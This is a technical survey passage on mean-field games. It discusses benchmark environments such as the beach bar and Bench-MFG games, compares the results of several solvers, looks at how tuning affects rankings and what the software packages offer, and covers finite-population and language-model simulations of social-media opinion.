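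The equilibrium is the best possible balance. Write it as μ*(x) = exp(−d(x))/Z, where Z makes the shares add up to 1. Then −d(x) equals log μ*(x) + log Z, and the average reward becomes

log Z − Σₓ μ(x) log[μ(x)/μ*(x)].

The sum is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between μ and μ*. It is zero when they are equal and positive otherwise, so the equilibrium crowd has the highest average reward. On the five-place beach, this maximum is log Z ≈ 0.70. An even spread gives 0.41, and sending everyone to the bar gives 0.

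Under the logarithmic penalty, newcomers do the same total harm wherever they go. If a small extra share δ arrives at a place with share μ, each agent already there loses about δ/μ. Those agents make up a share μ of the population, so together they lose about δ. When agents move from one place to another, the loss at the new place cancels the gain at the old one, and the planner has nothing to correct. The same cancellation happens at every step of the full game because the total population is constant and agents bear their own movement costs. Of the penalties that depend only on the share at an agent's own place, only multiples of the logarithm (plus a constant) always have this property.

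The planner's objective is also concave in the state-action distribution, and the forward equation is linear when movement does not depend on the crowd. In that case, standard convex optimisation software can approximate the equilibrium as closely as needed, without any method designed for games. Isobe and colleagues write that the equilibrium cannot be computed exactly, and there is no general formula for it.

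The Nash equilibrium and the social optimum coincide in this benchmark, so it can't distinguish between them, although Laurière and colleagues treat them as different problems. The linear-quadratic game of Perrin and colleagues has the same weakness. However, average reward is a valid measure of progress here.

A linear penalty restores the conflict, as in the stationary version by Magnino and colleagues. It has seven places and the reward

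−c₁|a| − c₂ d(x)² − α μ(x),

and in their main comparison they set c₁ = 2 and c₂ = α = 5. With free movement and no noise, everyone goes to the bar and receives −5. A planner would send a sixth of the population to each neighbouring place, which raises the average to −4.17. Similarly, on the continuous beach with free movement, the planner's crowd has a peak only half as high above the average density as the selfish one.

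The chosen parameter values create a different weakness in the stationary version. The reward at the bar is never below −5, even when everyone is there, and the reward elsewhere is never above −5, so crowding can never make another place more attractive than the bar. It can only affect whether returning is worth the movement penalty for an agent pushed away by noise. Magnino and colleagues themselves warn that parameter values can greatly change how hard a game is.

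The beach bar game has also been used to test learned best responses within fictitious play. Learning the best responses with PPO or DQN led to similar final exploitability to computing them exactly, although progress and variation between runs differed.

### The logarithm near zero

The logarithmic penalty makes the reward at an empty place infinite, because −log 0 is infinite. On the five-place beach, this happens after one round of best-response iteration, when everyone goes to the bar and leaves the other four places empty. Programs avoid this by setting a minimum share for the logarithm. MFGLib's default minimum is 10⁻²⁰, which caps the crowd term at about 46.

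In the original game with p = 0.5, an exact computation never reaches this floor. An agent always has at least a 25% chance of ending a step where it began, because noise can cancel its move. The share of agents at a place can therefore fall by at most a factor of four per step. Starting from an even spread over 100 places, the share at each place is still above 9 × 10⁻¹² after 15 steps, so the crowd term is at most about 25.

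A program that samples the population can easily reach the floor. Suppose a place holds 0.01% of the population, which makes the true crowd term 9.2. A simulation with 10,000 agents leaves that place empty about 37% of the time. The program then uses 46 instead, so a small sampling error creates a large, false incentive to go there.

Many theorems about mean-field games assume Lipschitz rewards, so they also don't cover the logarithm. Reducing a share from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁸ hardly changes the distribution, but it raises the reward at that place by 9.2. A floor makes the reward Lipschitz again, but with MFGLib's default the constant can be as large as 10²⁰, which makes any error bound proportional to it useless.

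The problem is most visible in small populations, because each player counts toward the crowd at its own place. If ten players share the five-place beach, one who stands alone at distance 2 is a tenth of the population. Its reward is −2 − log 0.1 ≈ 0.30, below the 0.70 that the infinite game predicts there, and the reward falls further if anyone else arrives.

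## Environments that isolate other difficulties, and comparisons across them

Much of the evidence about learning algorithms comes from one or two games. Even the survey by Laurière and colleagues illustrates its methods on a single benchmark problem. In *Bench-MFG*, Magnino and colleagues collect games that each add a different difficulty and run the same eight solvers on all of them. The games are stationary, with discounted rewards and finitely many states.

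| Game | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Move forward | Nothing: agents don't interact |
| Coordination game | Interaction too weak to change anyone's choice |
| Beach bar | Dislike of crowds |
| Two bars | Attraction to crowds, so several equilibria |
| Four rooms | Spreading out through a large space |
| Rock-paper-scissors | Cycling |
| Epidemic | Infection risk that depends on the population |
| Kinetic congestion | Crowds that block movement |

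### Little or no interaction

In the move forward environment, agents stand in a row of seven places, numbered 0 to 6. At each step an agent stays or moves one place, and noise shifts it by −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability. The reward is the agent's place number, with 0.1 subtracted if it chose to move. Agents don't affect one another, so this is an ordinary Markov decision process, and a single best response solves it. Fictitious play takes longer because it averages over its past policies, and the starting policy's weight in that average shrinks only gradually.

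In the coordination game, which illustrated the limits of contraction arguments earlier, agents stay or switch between two places. Staying is always best, so despite the game's name, agents have nothing to coordinate. If the penalty is C for switching and α times the share of agents at the same place for crowding, staying is best whenever C is larger than α/(1 − γ), or 10α at γ = 0.9. With probability 0.1, a reset overrides the choice and puts the agent in one of the two places at random. The game includes resets because a population that always stayed put could otherwise settle into any split.

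Both games are useful for finding bugs, but they can't show whether an algorithm copes with a population that reacts to it.

### Two bars and several equilibria

The two-bar game uses the same seven places, with bars at places 2 and 4. The reward is

−c₁|a| − c₂ × (distance to the nearer bar) + α μ(x),

so agents like company. In their main test, Magnino and colleagues set α = 60, c₂ = 15 and c₁ = 0.5. Mirror descent and particle swarm optimization reached different equilibria, although both had low exploitability.

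Leaving noise aside, when α is much larger than c₂, the game has an equilibrium at each of the seven places, with everyone gathered there. Magnino and colleagues write that it has exactly two, with everyone at one bar or everyone at the other. But if everyone stands at place 3, between the bars, each agent receives 60 − 15 = 45 per step, while an agent who goes alone to a bar receives 0. Even at place 0, two places from the nearer bar, each agent in a full crowd receives 30 per step and has no reason to leave. Some of the seven equilibria give agents twice the reward of others.

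The game is also easier to solve than one would expect of a non-monotone game. A best response sends agents to the most attractive place, which makes that place even more attractive, so later best responses send them there too. Particle swarm optimization reached an exploitability of roughly 0.00001 in about a second with only 50 candidate policies. With 200 or 400 candidates, all four runs ended at 7.629 × 10⁻⁶, which equals 2⁻¹⁷ to the printed precision. This looks like the rounding error of 32-bit arithmetic, so there was probably nothing left to improve.

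Which equilibrium an algorithm finds can depend heavily on where it starts. In the herd game of Guo and Laurière, most runs that started very close to one of the three known equilibria ended nearest to it. When runs started up to 20 times further away, only 37% on average ended nearest to that equilibrium, barely better than choosing one of the three at random.

### Four rooms

Four rooms is an 11 × 11 grid with 104 open cells, divided by two crossing walls into four rooms connected by four doors. Agents can stay or move one cell in any of four directions, and noise then adds another random move or none. The reward is −α log μ(x), with no penalty for moving, so their only incentive is to avoid one another. In equilibrium they spread evenly over the four rooms.

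Agents don't have to explore to solve the game, although Magnino and colleagues describe it as exploration. If every agent always chooses to stay, only the noise moves them. When the agents are evenly spread and a blocked move leaves an agent where it is, as many agents move from each cell to its neighbour as move back, so they stay evenly spread. All cells then give the same reward and no agent can gain by deviating, so "always stay" is an exact equilibrium.

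A finite-horizon version that starts with all agents in one corner would be harder, because they would have to find the doors and spread across the rooms before time ran out. The stationary version avoids most of this difficulty because it has no starting distribution.

Particle swarm optimization still did poorly. In one set of runs, raising the number of candidates from 50 to 800 reduced its exploitability only from 0.99 to 0.64. A policy for this game consists of more than 500 numbers, compared with 21 for the two bars, and the method searches poorly in so many dimensions even when a very simple solution exists.

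### Rock-paper-scissors

Each agent chooses rock, paper or scissors, and its reward is the share of agents it beats minus the share that beat it. If half the population chooses rock, 30% paper and 20% scissors, the rewards are −0.1 for rock, 0.3 for paper and −0.2 for scissors. Best-response iteration then moves everyone to paper, then to scissors, then to rock, and repeats this cycle indefinitely.

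In this game, every win for one agent is a loss for another, so the average reward is zero whatever the population does and cannot be used to measure progress.

Magnino and colleagues report that mirror descent does particularly well here. Part of the reason may be the game's symmetry. The equilibrium is an even split, which agents reach by choosing at random. At a high temperature, mirror descent chooses almost at random from the outset, so a search for the best settings can select a high temperature that solves the game even though the algorithm barely responds to it.

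Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *MFGLib*, use an uneven version that prevents this. If R, P and S are the shares at rock, paper and scissors, the rewards are:

- rock: 2S − P
- paper: 4R − 2S
- scissors: 6P − 3R

Setting the three rewards equal gives an equilibrium with about 34% at rock, 26% at paper and 40% at scissors. This version isn't even weakly monotone. If a share δ of the population shifts from scissors to rock, the reward at rock falls by 2δ and the reward at scissors by 3δ, so the monotonicity sum is −2δ² + 3δ² = δ², which is positive. According to MFGLib's documentation, the game follows a 1964 example by Shapley in which classical fictitious play does not converge.

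### When the population changes how agents move

In the remaining two games, the transition probabilities depend on the mean field, so the theorems for monotone games don't apply.

The epidemic game has two states, susceptible and infected. Each agent chooses a level of socialising, u, from 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. A susceptible agent becomes infected with probability 0.5u times the infected share of the population, and an infected agent recovers with probability 0.1. The reward is u for a susceptible agent and u - 5 for an infected agent.

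If everyone socialises fully, the infection settles at 80% of the population. Avoiding others is then the best response, but if everyone does so, the infection dies out and socialising becomes safe again. The equilibrium lies in between, where susceptible agents are indifferent between socialising and avoiding others. With a discount factor of 0.9, assumed here for illustration, about 11% of the population is infected and susceptible agents choose an average u of 0.22.

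In a second equilibrium, nobody is infected and everyone socialises. When everyone chooses u = 1, the distributions with 0% and 80% infected are both stationary, although Magnino and colleagues assume that each policy has only one stationary distribution. The result can therefore depend on how many infected agents the forward equation starts with.

Their program also rounds infection probabilities to whole percentage points. Near the 11% equilibrium, an agent with u = 0.25 has a true risk of 1.3% per step, which the program rounds to 1%. When fewer than 1% are infected, the rounded risk is zero even for agents who socialise fully. The usual existence proof requires transition probabilities to change continuously with the mean field, but the rounding makes them jump.

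Kinetic congestion takes place on a 5 × 5 grid with a target in one corner. An agent loses 1 at every step it spends away from the target, and 0.1 whenever it tries to move. A move into a cell that holds a share m of the population succeeds with probability 1 − m/0.18, and always fails if m is 0.18 or more. Magnino and colleagues observe that every agent is at rest at the equilibrium they computed.

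This follows from the rules, which also give the game infinitely many equilibria. Once 18% of the population is at the target, nobody else can enter. Trying to move gains the others nothing and lowers their reward by 0.1, so they do best to stay where they are. Any population at rest with at least 18% at the target is therefore in equilibrium. Exploitability is zero whether 18% or all of the population has arrived, but the average reward per step is −0.82 in the first case and 0 in the second, so a reader also needs to know how many agents reached the target to judge a solver here.

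Congestion can also slow agents down instead of blocking them. In a traffic game by Guo and Laurière, drivers choose a route through a small road network and want to arrive early. Two of the roads become slower as more cars use them. The program rounds travel times down to whole time steps, so a slight increase in traffic can either have no effect or delay everyone on the road by a full step.

### Random games

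A researcher who designs a game by hand may unintentionally favour some algorithms. Magnino and colleagues therefore also generate games at random. They call these games MF-Garnets, after Garnets, a family of random single-agent problems from the 1990s.

The generator starts with random base probabilities P⁰ for moving between states. The branching factor limits how many next states each action can lead to. The generator then adds an effect of the population:

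w(s, a, s′) = Σ_y Ω(s, a, s′, y) μ(y),

where each coefficient Ω comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Two random numbers c and ρ between 0 and 1 set the weights of the base game and the interaction. There are two ways to combine them:

- additive: c P⁰(s′ | s, a) + ρ w(s, a, s′)
- multiplicative: P⁰(s′ | s, a) × [c + ρ w(s, a, s′)]

The program sets negative results to zero in the additive form and a negative bracket to zero in the multiplicative form, then rescales the results to add up to 1. In the multiplicative form the population can only raise or lower the probability of moves that the base game allows, whereas in the additive form it can also make new moves possible. Rewards have the same two forms, with a random base reward for each state and action.

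MFGLib has a simpler random environment whose rewards are random linear functions of the mean field plus a constant. A softmax turns similar functions into transition probabilities, so an agent can move from any state to any other in one step.

### How the solvers compare

All eight solvers in the main comparison compute exactly from the rules of the game, so the results don't measure errors from sampling. Magnino and colleagues tried PPO and DQN only on the one-bar game.

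Within each hand-made game, the solvers start from the same random policies, which can make one action up to e¹⁰ (about 22,000) times as likely as another. The results are for each solver's best settings over four seeds.

The best solver varied by game in Magnino and colleagues' experiments. It was mirror descent in four rooms, particle swarm optimization in the epidemic and a softmax version of policy iteration in kinetic congestion. Particle swarm optimization beat fictitious play on several of the hand-made games. Magnino and colleagues were surprised that fictitious play also converged in games that aren't monotone. This is less surprising in the two-bar game, because that is a potential game in which each best response reinforces the last.

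The ranking is different in the random games. The table shows the mean final exploitability over ten games of each type. The first word in each heading describes how the population affects movement, and the second describes how it affects rewards.

| Solver | 5 states, additive / multiplicative | 5 states, multiplicative / multiplicative | 25 states, additive / additive | 25 states, multiplicative / additive |
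|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-response iteration | 1.65 | 0.07 | 0.0010 | 0.0002 |
| Damped iteration | 1.45 | 0.04 | 0.0009 | 0.00003 |
| Fictitious play | 0.62 | 0.01 | 0.0026 | 0.0003 |
| Policy iteration | 1.87 | 0.04 | 0.0030 | 0.0027 |
| Policy iteration, averaged mean field | 2.32 | 0.32 | 0.0010 | 0.0003 |
| Policy iteration, softmax | 1.06 | 0.74 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Online mirror descent | 2.31 | 1.01 | 1.44 | 1.47 |
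| Particle swarm optimization | 0.23 | 0.18 | 3.86 | 4.02 |

Mirror descent is among the worst methods here, though it is often the best on hand-made games. On the 25-state games, its exploitability is more than a thousand times that of plain best-response iteration. Particle swarm optimization is best in the first column and worst in the last two.

Some of the smaller differences depend on very few games. In the second column, the standard deviations imply that best-response iteration, damped iteration and the first two versions of policy iteration each failed on one game and came close to solving the other nine. Their ranking depends on how badly each did on the game it failed.

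Best-response iteration never settles in the two-place game but does well on the larger random games, probably because interaction weakens as these games grow. If the population is spread evenly over n states, w is an average of n independent random numbers, and its standard deviation is 1/√n, or 0.45 with 5 states, 0.2 with 25 and 0.05 with 400. The base game does not shrink in the same way, so a large random game is close to one without interaction, which a single best response nearly solves.

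The scaling test fits this explanation. Magnino and colleagues increased the number of states to 400, with six actions and a branching factor of six. In games with additive movement and multiplicative rewards, the exploitability of best-response iteration was below 0.02 at 400 states, compared with 1.65 in the five-state games of the same type. With multiplicative movement and additive rewards, it was below 0.001 at 400 states. In both 400-state tests, particle swarm optimization ended with exploitability above 5 and took about 430 seconds, while most of the other solvers took about 180.

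If interaction is weak in these games, it is probably not the reason mirror descent does badly. Softmax policy iteration also did badly, which suggests that both methods spread probability over too many actions. Mirror descent should concentrate on fewer actions as its action values add up, so a larger step size or more iterations might remove much of its error. To test large populations properly, the generator would have to strengthen the interaction as the number of states grows.

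Guo and Laurière used a finite-horizon epidemic game to test MF-OMO, a method that treats equilibrium as an optimisation problem and that *Bench-MFG* leaves out. They compared it with mirror descent, fictitious play and a method based on entropy regularisation, giving all the methods similar total running times. In the 50-step game, only MF-OMO with the Adam optimiser reduced exploitability below 1% of its initial value. In the 100-step game, two other versions of MF-OMO also did.

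### What tuning does to a ranking

Algorithms with many settings to try can gain a large advantage over those with few or none. If the settings made no real difference and scores varied only by chance, following a normal distribution, the best of 3 scores would be expected to be about 0.8 standard deviations better than average, the best of 81 about 2.4, and the best of 243 about 2.8.

Wibault and colleagues used MFAX, their own software, to test 3 hyperparameter combinations for SPG and RSPG, 81 for each of the two versions of PPO, and 243 for deep mirror descent. The larger searches favour the competing methods, so a difference in tuning effort cannot explain RSPG's success.

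But three values are a coarse search. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, reran SPG and RSPG on the linear-quadratic game in MFAX, with ten seeds and the same three learning rates. The mean final exploitabilities were:

| Learning rate | SPG | RSPG |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 1,824 | 1,316 |
| 0.001 | 153 | 60 |
| 0.01 | 87 | 797 |

RSPG does better than SPG at the two lower rates and nine times worse at the highest. With each method at its best rate, RSPG does better, 60 to 87, but the difference is only about one and a half standard errors. SPG was still improving at the highest rate tested, so a higher one might have done better. Rawat concludes that comparing the best attainable results would require a wider search.

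Tuning an algorithm separately for each game also hides how sensitive it is to its settings. Guo and Laurière used the same settings in all their crowd simulations. In the concert room without random movement, mirror descent with a step size of 0.1 was the best method when the congestion weight was 1. When the weight was 10, the same step size left exploitability high, while a step size of 0.01 reduced it to 0.66. Mirror descent multiplies action values by the step size, so stronger congestion calls for smaller steps. A table with the best result for each game would show two fairly good scores for mirror descent but omit the tenfold change in step size.

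Tuning also takes time that convergence plots leave out. MFGLib includes an automatic tuner, which Guo and colleagues demonstrate on their uneven rock-paper-scissors game. In this demonstration, the tuner tries 50 combinations of settings for 300 iterations each, so the 300-iteration curve in their plot comes after 15,000 iterations of tuning on the same game.

The tuner can also choose settings for several games at once. A fairer comparison would tune each algorithm on one set of random games and report its results on another. MF-Garnets suit this because the generator can produce as many new games as needed.

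### The software

Four open-source packages cover most of this work, and they differ mainly in the kinds of games they support.

| Package | Main use | Common noise |
|---|---|---|
| OpenSpiel | Finite-horizon games, within a large general library of games | No |
| MFGLib | Defining and solving finite-horizon games with known rules | No |
| MFAX | Games with shared shocks and hidden information | Yes |
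| Bench-MFG | Comparing solvers on stationary games | No |

OpenSpiel is the broadest, since mean-field games are only one of its modules. According to Guo and colleagues, its documentation describes the mean-field code as experimental and recommended only for internal use. Guo and Laurière nevertheless used it for their crowd and traffic simulations.

MFGLib has ten built-in environments, and users can add their own by writing a reward function and a transition function. In one built-in game, a crowd evacuates a building whose staircases are at opposite corners of each floor, so the crowd has to cross every floor on its way down. In another, competing firms manage stocks of raw materials, and their total output determines the price. Guo and colleagues report that Amazon's advertising business has used the library in research and production.

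MFAX can update the mean field either exactly or from simulated agents, and it supports training on several starting distributions at once. Magnino and colleagues provide Bench-MFG in ordinary Python and in a GPU version, which they found to be 10 to 100 times faster than existing Python code.

Wibault and colleagues also timed one exact mean-field update of a linear-quadratic game in OpenSpiel and MFGLib, but not in Bench-MFG. The last column multiplies each measured time by 30,000, the number of updates in 1,000 iterations of a 30-step game.

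| Package | One update | 30,000 updates |
|---|---|---|
| MFAX | 0.30 milliseconds | 9 seconds |
| OpenSpiel | 5.4 milliseconds | 2.7 minutes |
| MFGLib | 358 milliseconds | 3 hours |

MFAX is faster partly because it never builds the full table of transitions between states, which is mostly zeros when agents can move only a short distance. These times don't include the search for better policies, and the ratios could differ in games where agents can reach most states in one step.

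### A macroeconomic environment

The largest environment in MFAX is based on an economic model that Krusell and Smith published in 1998 to study how differences in wealth between households affect an economy with booms and recessions. A household's state is its wealth and its earning ability. At each step, it chooses what fraction of its resources to consume and saves the rest. Wibault and colleagues use a grid of 200 wealth levels by 5 earning levels for the states and give households 20 levels of consumption to choose from.

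Households affect one another through prices. If K is average wealth, L is average earning ability and z is the current productivity shock, then

interest rate = 0.36 eᶻ (K/L)^(−0.64),

wage = 0.64 eᶻ (K/L)^0.36.

With z = 0 and K/L = 10, the interest rate is 8.2% and the wage is 1.5. If households save until K/L = 40, the interest rate falls to 3.4% and the wage rises to 2.4. A household therefore earns less on its savings as others save more, much as a place becomes less attractive as it gets more crowded. The reward is −1/c for consumption c, so a little extra consumption is worth most to the poorest households.

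This environment is much more complex than the toy games. Prices affect a household's wealth at the next step, so the transitions depend on the population. Productivity shocks can take any value, so it is impossible to list all possible histories. The environment also has ten times as many states as the other MFAX environments.

In one respect, however, the game is as simple as the linear-quadratic one, because the population affects a household's rewards and movement only through K/L. Households see both the wage and the interest rate. Dividing the wage by the interest rate gives 1.78 × K/L, and either price then gives z. The full distribution of wealth matters only for predicting future prices. Rawat notes that economists traditionally summarise this distribution by a few statistics, and reports that the developers of SPG found that giving agents a short history of prices hardly changed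 the solution.

Discounting helps to explain why SPG and RSPG had similar exploitability here, although only RSPG, which remembers past prices, learned to spend its wealth near the end. The game lasts 128 steps with a discount factor of 0.95, so a reward at the end has 0.95¹²⁸ ≈ 0.0014 times the weight of one at the start. Leaving wealth unspent at the end therefore adds almost nothing to exploitability.

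Deep mirror descent did worse than the other methods, but some of its disadvantage may come from how it represents actions rather than how it searches for an equilibrium. It treated the 20 consumption levels as unrelated options, while the other methods used a smooth distribution over them. In a separate test, Wibault and colleagues found that policies with such a distribution consistently beat policies that treated the levels as unrelated.

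## Tests with finite populations and with agents that learn separately

Most of the runs described so far use one program to search for a policy, on the assumption that an infinite population will adopt it. Other studies use a finite number of agents or let each agent learn from its own experience.

The most direct approach is to let every agent learn alone, as if the others' behaviour were fixed. Cui, Tahir and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Large-Population Systems and Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, report that this approach has repeatedly matched the best methods on cooperative benchmarks. But those benchmarks usually have at most ten agents, and convergence gets harder with more.

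### Responding to the neighbours' average action

An early attempt to handle more agents was mean-field Q-learning, which *Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced. Each agent j learns action values of the form

Qʲ(s, aʲ, āʲ), where āʲ = (1/Nʲ) Σₖ aᵏ.

Here aʲ is the agent's own action, and āʲ is the average action of its Nʲ neighbours. When there are only a few possible actions, āʲ lists the share of neighbours taking each one. Because āʲ doesn't record which neighbour did what, an agent with ten neighbours and five possible actions has to distinguish about a thousand combinations of head-counts instead of nearly ten million combinations of individual actions.

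Each agent's best action depends on the average, which in turn depends on what all the agents do. The algorithm therefore computes the average from the agents' current policies, lets each agent respond to it, and repeats both steps.

One of the first tests was the Ising model, which physicists use to study magnetism. Each agent has a fixed place on a grid and chooses up (+1) or down (−1). Its reward is λ/2 times the sum of aʲaᵏ over its neighbours, where aʲ is its own choice and aᵏ is a neighbour's, so it earns more by matching them. If three of four neighbours choose up, the average of their choices is 0.5, and an agent that also chooses up earns (λ/2) × 4 × 0.5 = λ. The reward depends on the neighbours' choices only through their average, so an agent loses no relevant information by using the average instead of the individual choices.

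Despite its name, mean-field Q-learning does not solve a mean-field game. *Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a survey, notes that its mean-field term leaves out the distribution over states. On the beach, for example, the average action may be "stay" whether people are crowded around the bar or evenly spread out. The state s has to supply the missing information, and if s lists everyone's position, the exponential growth returns. Agents also respond to the current average action of their neighbours rather than to a forecast of the whole population. The method therefore tests whether an average can replace individual neighbours, which is different from testing the approximation of a finite population by an infinite one.

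### Independent learning with a guarantee

Yardim, Cayci and colleagues (2022), in *Policy Mirror Ascent for Efficient and Independent Learning in Mean Field Games*, study N agents who learn a stationary mean-field equilibrium without a central program. Each agent sees only its own states, actions and rewards. The agents play one long game without resets, and no simulator can set the population's distribution. Yardim and colleagues give the example of a road network, where forcing thousands of drivers into a particular configuration would be difficult and expensive.

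All agents follow the same procedure, and the only thing they have to agree on in advance is the number of rounds:

```
repeat for K rounds:
    keep the policy fixed and estimate its action values q,
        waiting several steps between updates
    in every state s, replace the policy π(s) with the
        distribution u that maximises
        (average of q under u) + h(u) − |u − π(s)|² / (2η)
```

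The waiting steps give the population time to settle and make successive observations less dependent on each other. In the last line, h is a bonus for randomness, such as entropy, and the final term penalises large policy changes. A larger η allows larger changes.

Yardim and colleagues prove that every agent's policy ends up, on average, within

ε + O(1/√N)

of the equilibrium policy. The agents can make ε as small as they like by collecting more data. The second term comes from the finite population and doesn't shrink with further learning.

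Learning separately can also require more data. If a central program learns from one agent's experience and gives everyone the same policy, the number of steps grows roughly as 1/ε². For independent learners it grows roughly as 1/ε²⁺ᵃ, where a depends on the game and is zero if the game is smooth enough. With a = 1, halving ε would take eight times as many steps instead of four. Independent learners need the extra data because their different experiences lead them to different policies, while the equilibrium requires them all to have the same one. Yardim and colleagues suspect that a better proof might show that less extra data is needed.

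The guarantee also has the usual bias from regularisation, which neither more data nor more agents can remove, because the agents converge to the equilibrium of the game with the bonus h. The theorem shows that agents can learn without a central learner, but its proof needs h to favour randomness strongly and assumes that the population settles to a single distribution under every fixed policy.

### Removing the regularisation error

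*MF-OML* (Hu and Zhang, 2024) avoids this permanent error for monotone games but brings back the central program. Its algorithm isn't given the rules of the game and learns them by having N agents play repeatedly. In each episode, one randomly chosen agent picks its actions at random while the others follow the current policy, and the program learns only from that agent's experience. Because it is just one agent in N, it can try every action without changing the crowd much.

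Movement must not depend on the population, so the program can estimate the transition probabilities from all past episodes. Rewards do depend on the population, so it can estimate them only from episodes with the current policy. It then updates the state-action mean field d:

d ← Proj[ d + α ( r(d) − ηd ) ],

where r(d) contains the estimated rewards and Proj finds the nearest mean field that is consistent with the estimated movement rules. The term ηd is a small additional crowding penalty that makes the iteration converge. In a game of T steps, it changes exploitability by at most 2Tη, and the algorithm can use a smaller η when there are more agents and more episodes. Some games don't need the penalty at all because they are strongly monotone, meaning that the monotonicity sum is at most −λ times the squared distance between the two mean fields, for some positive λ. The two-place game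 meets this condition with λ = 1. The beach bar game does not, because two crowds with the same positions but different moves have the same crowding penalties.

Hu and Zhang measure regret, the total over M episodes of what an agent could on average have gained by deviating. Dividing their bounds by M gives the average gain per episode, up to constants and logarithms:

| Type of game | Learning error | Finite-population error |
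|---|---|---|
| Strongly monotone | M^(−1/4) | N^(−1/2) |
| Monotone | M^(−1/12) | N^(−1/6) |

Both errors tend to zero, but very slowly in the second row. Halving the learning error takes 4,096 times as many episodes, and halving the finite-population error takes 64 times as many agents. With a million episodes and a million agents, the two terms are still about 0.32 and 0.1 before multiplying by the constants. Hu and Zhang show that learning in a finite population does not require permanent regularisation, although their bounds don't guarantee that it will be fast. They do not show that agents can learn separately, because one program collects the data and sets everyone's policy.

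### Sharing policies over a network

In *Networked Communication for Decentralised Agents in Mean-Field Games*, Benjamin and Abate propose a compromise between learning with a central program and learning independently. Their agents learn as in the independent algorithm above, but after each policy update they broadcast their policy and a score to every agent within a certain distance. Each agent then adopts one of the policies it has received, or keeps its own, with probabilities proportional to exp(score/τ). If an agent's policy scores 2 and its only neighbour's scores 3, the agent switches with probability 0.73 at τ = 1 and almost certainly at τ = 0.1.

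In theory, communication helps because it reduces the number of different policies in the population. Suppose the network is fixed and connected, agents always adopt the policy with the highest score, and the longest of the shortest paths between any two agents has d links. After C rounds of communication, the part of the gap between the independent and centralised error bounds that remains is roughly

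(1 − 1/d)ᶜ

if C is less than d. It is zero once C reaches d, because by then a single policy has reached everyone. With d = 5, one round would leave 80% of the gap and three rounds about half.

Benjamin and Abate ran the centralised, networked and independent algorithms as the theory prescribes, but none learned in a practical amount of time. They therefore let the agents store their experience and reuse it several times, removed the waiting steps and set the entropy bonus to zero. The agents learned with these changes, but the theoretical guarantees no longer apply.

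The tests used two grid games, the gathering game mentioned earlier and one in which agents have to meet at one of several targets. A single round of communication per update made a large difference. In the gathering game, independent agents hardly seemed to learn, while networked agents did about as well as the centralised version unless their broadcast range was very short. In the target game, agents with the shortest range ended with about the same exploitability as independent agents but much higher rewards, so communication helped them find a better equilibrium.

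The theory explains only part of this success. Its comparison of the error bounds assumes that scores don't depend on how good the policies are. In the experiments, an agent's score was the return it had just received, so better policies spread, as in an evolutionary algorithm. One round was probably enough because better policies spread, rather than because the agents' policies became more similar.

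Both games also reward agreement, so copying a neighbour is useful in itself. Copying could be harmful in a game that penalises crowding. If an evenly split population in the two-place game copied its more successful members, everyone would go to A and earn nothing. An agent who knows of an uncrowded place would also have a reason to keep it secret. The experiments show that agents can coordinate without a central learner when they want to do the same thing, but they don't test whether agents can do so when they need to avoid crowds.

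### Playing with thousands of agents

*Mean-Field Diffuser* uses the largest finite populations in these studies, with 100 to 10,000 agents. Its agents learn offline, from 1,000 recorded episodes per dataset. The method trains a diffusion model to turn random noise into plans for what each agent will do next. Planning jointly for all N agents would take too much computation, so the model starts with about √N plans, or 100 for 10,000 agents, and branches them into N plans as it removes the noise. Each agent carries out the first action of its plan, and then the model plans again.

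The method tests whether a small sample can represent a large population. The three games are the Ising model, a battle between two teams on a grid, and Gaussian Squeeze, in which all agents share a reward that depends on the sum of their actions. Returns are scaled so that random play scores 0 and the expert policy, which comes from mean-field Q-learning, scores 100. In the battle game with 1,000 agents and data from half-trained policies, the method scored 75.8. The best competing method, which also used a mean-field diffusion model, scored 68.4, and a diffusion model that planned for all agents jointly scored 37.6. Removing the interaction between each plan and the rest of the population lowered the score by an average of 25 points across the three games.

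The four methods that worsened most as the population grew all fell below 20 at 10,000 agents. Mean-Field Diffuser improved with more agents, though it gained little beyond 5,000. A sample of 50 to 100 agents was enough to reach nearly the highest return. The stated Ising grid has only 400 places and the battle grid 2,025, so the largest runs presumably used larger grids.

The results say less about equilibrium. The training objective is average reward, so the method aims at the social optimum. With 10,000 agents, the measured exploitability was below 0.02 in the Ising model and Gaussian Squeeze and below 0.05 in the battle game, after division by

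r_max × H / (1 − γ),

where r_max is the largest possible size of a reward in one step and H is the number of steps in a plan. This divisor is far too large. Discounted rewards can never add up to more than r_max/(1 − γ), so no deviator can gain more than twice that amount, and the normalised value cannot exceed 2/H. In the battle game, where H is 100, the maximum is 0.02. Every policy would therefore score below 0.05, including a random one. In Gaussian Squeeze, where H is 50, the maximum is 0.04. One agent in 10,000 can also hardly change the shared reward there, so even a poor policy would usually have low exploitability.

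The trend in exploitability is more informative than its exact values. Exploitability fell as the number of agents N grew, in line with the predicted 1/√N rate, but levelled off above zero because the model was imperfectly trained.

### Comparing a simulated population with a real one

None of these experiments tests whether real people behave as the model assumes. *MF-LLM* (Mi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares simulated responses with real ones, using language models instead of reward-maximising agents to simulate how users of Weibo, a Chinese social network, respond to news and rumours. The mean field is a short text that describes public opinion. One language model writes a user's response from the user's profile and this text, and a second updates the text to reflect the new responses. The simulation begins with some real responses and continues with generated ones.

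Mi and colleagues train both models on real data. The first learns to assign higher probability to the responses that users wrote. The second learns to keep only what helps predict the next responses.

Another language model labels each real and simulated response by sentiment, stance, belief in the rumour and several other features. Mi and colleagues then measure the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the real and simulated distributions of these labels at each step. This tests whether the simulation reproduces the mix of opinions over time, not the wording of individual posts.

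| What the model sees besides the user's profile and the topic | Divergence from real data |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.97 |
| The most recent responses | 1.28 |
| The most popular responses | 1.29 |
| The population summary, without extra training | 0.65 |
| The population summary, with extra training | 0.51 |

The last figure is 47% lower than the first. Showing the model a few individual responses made the simulation worse than showing it none, while a summary of the whole population made it better. This supports the mean-field assumption that people respond to the general state of opinion more than to particular individuals. The evidence was weaker for a larger language model from the same family, where the summary reduced the divergence by only 12% and the most popular responses also helped a little.

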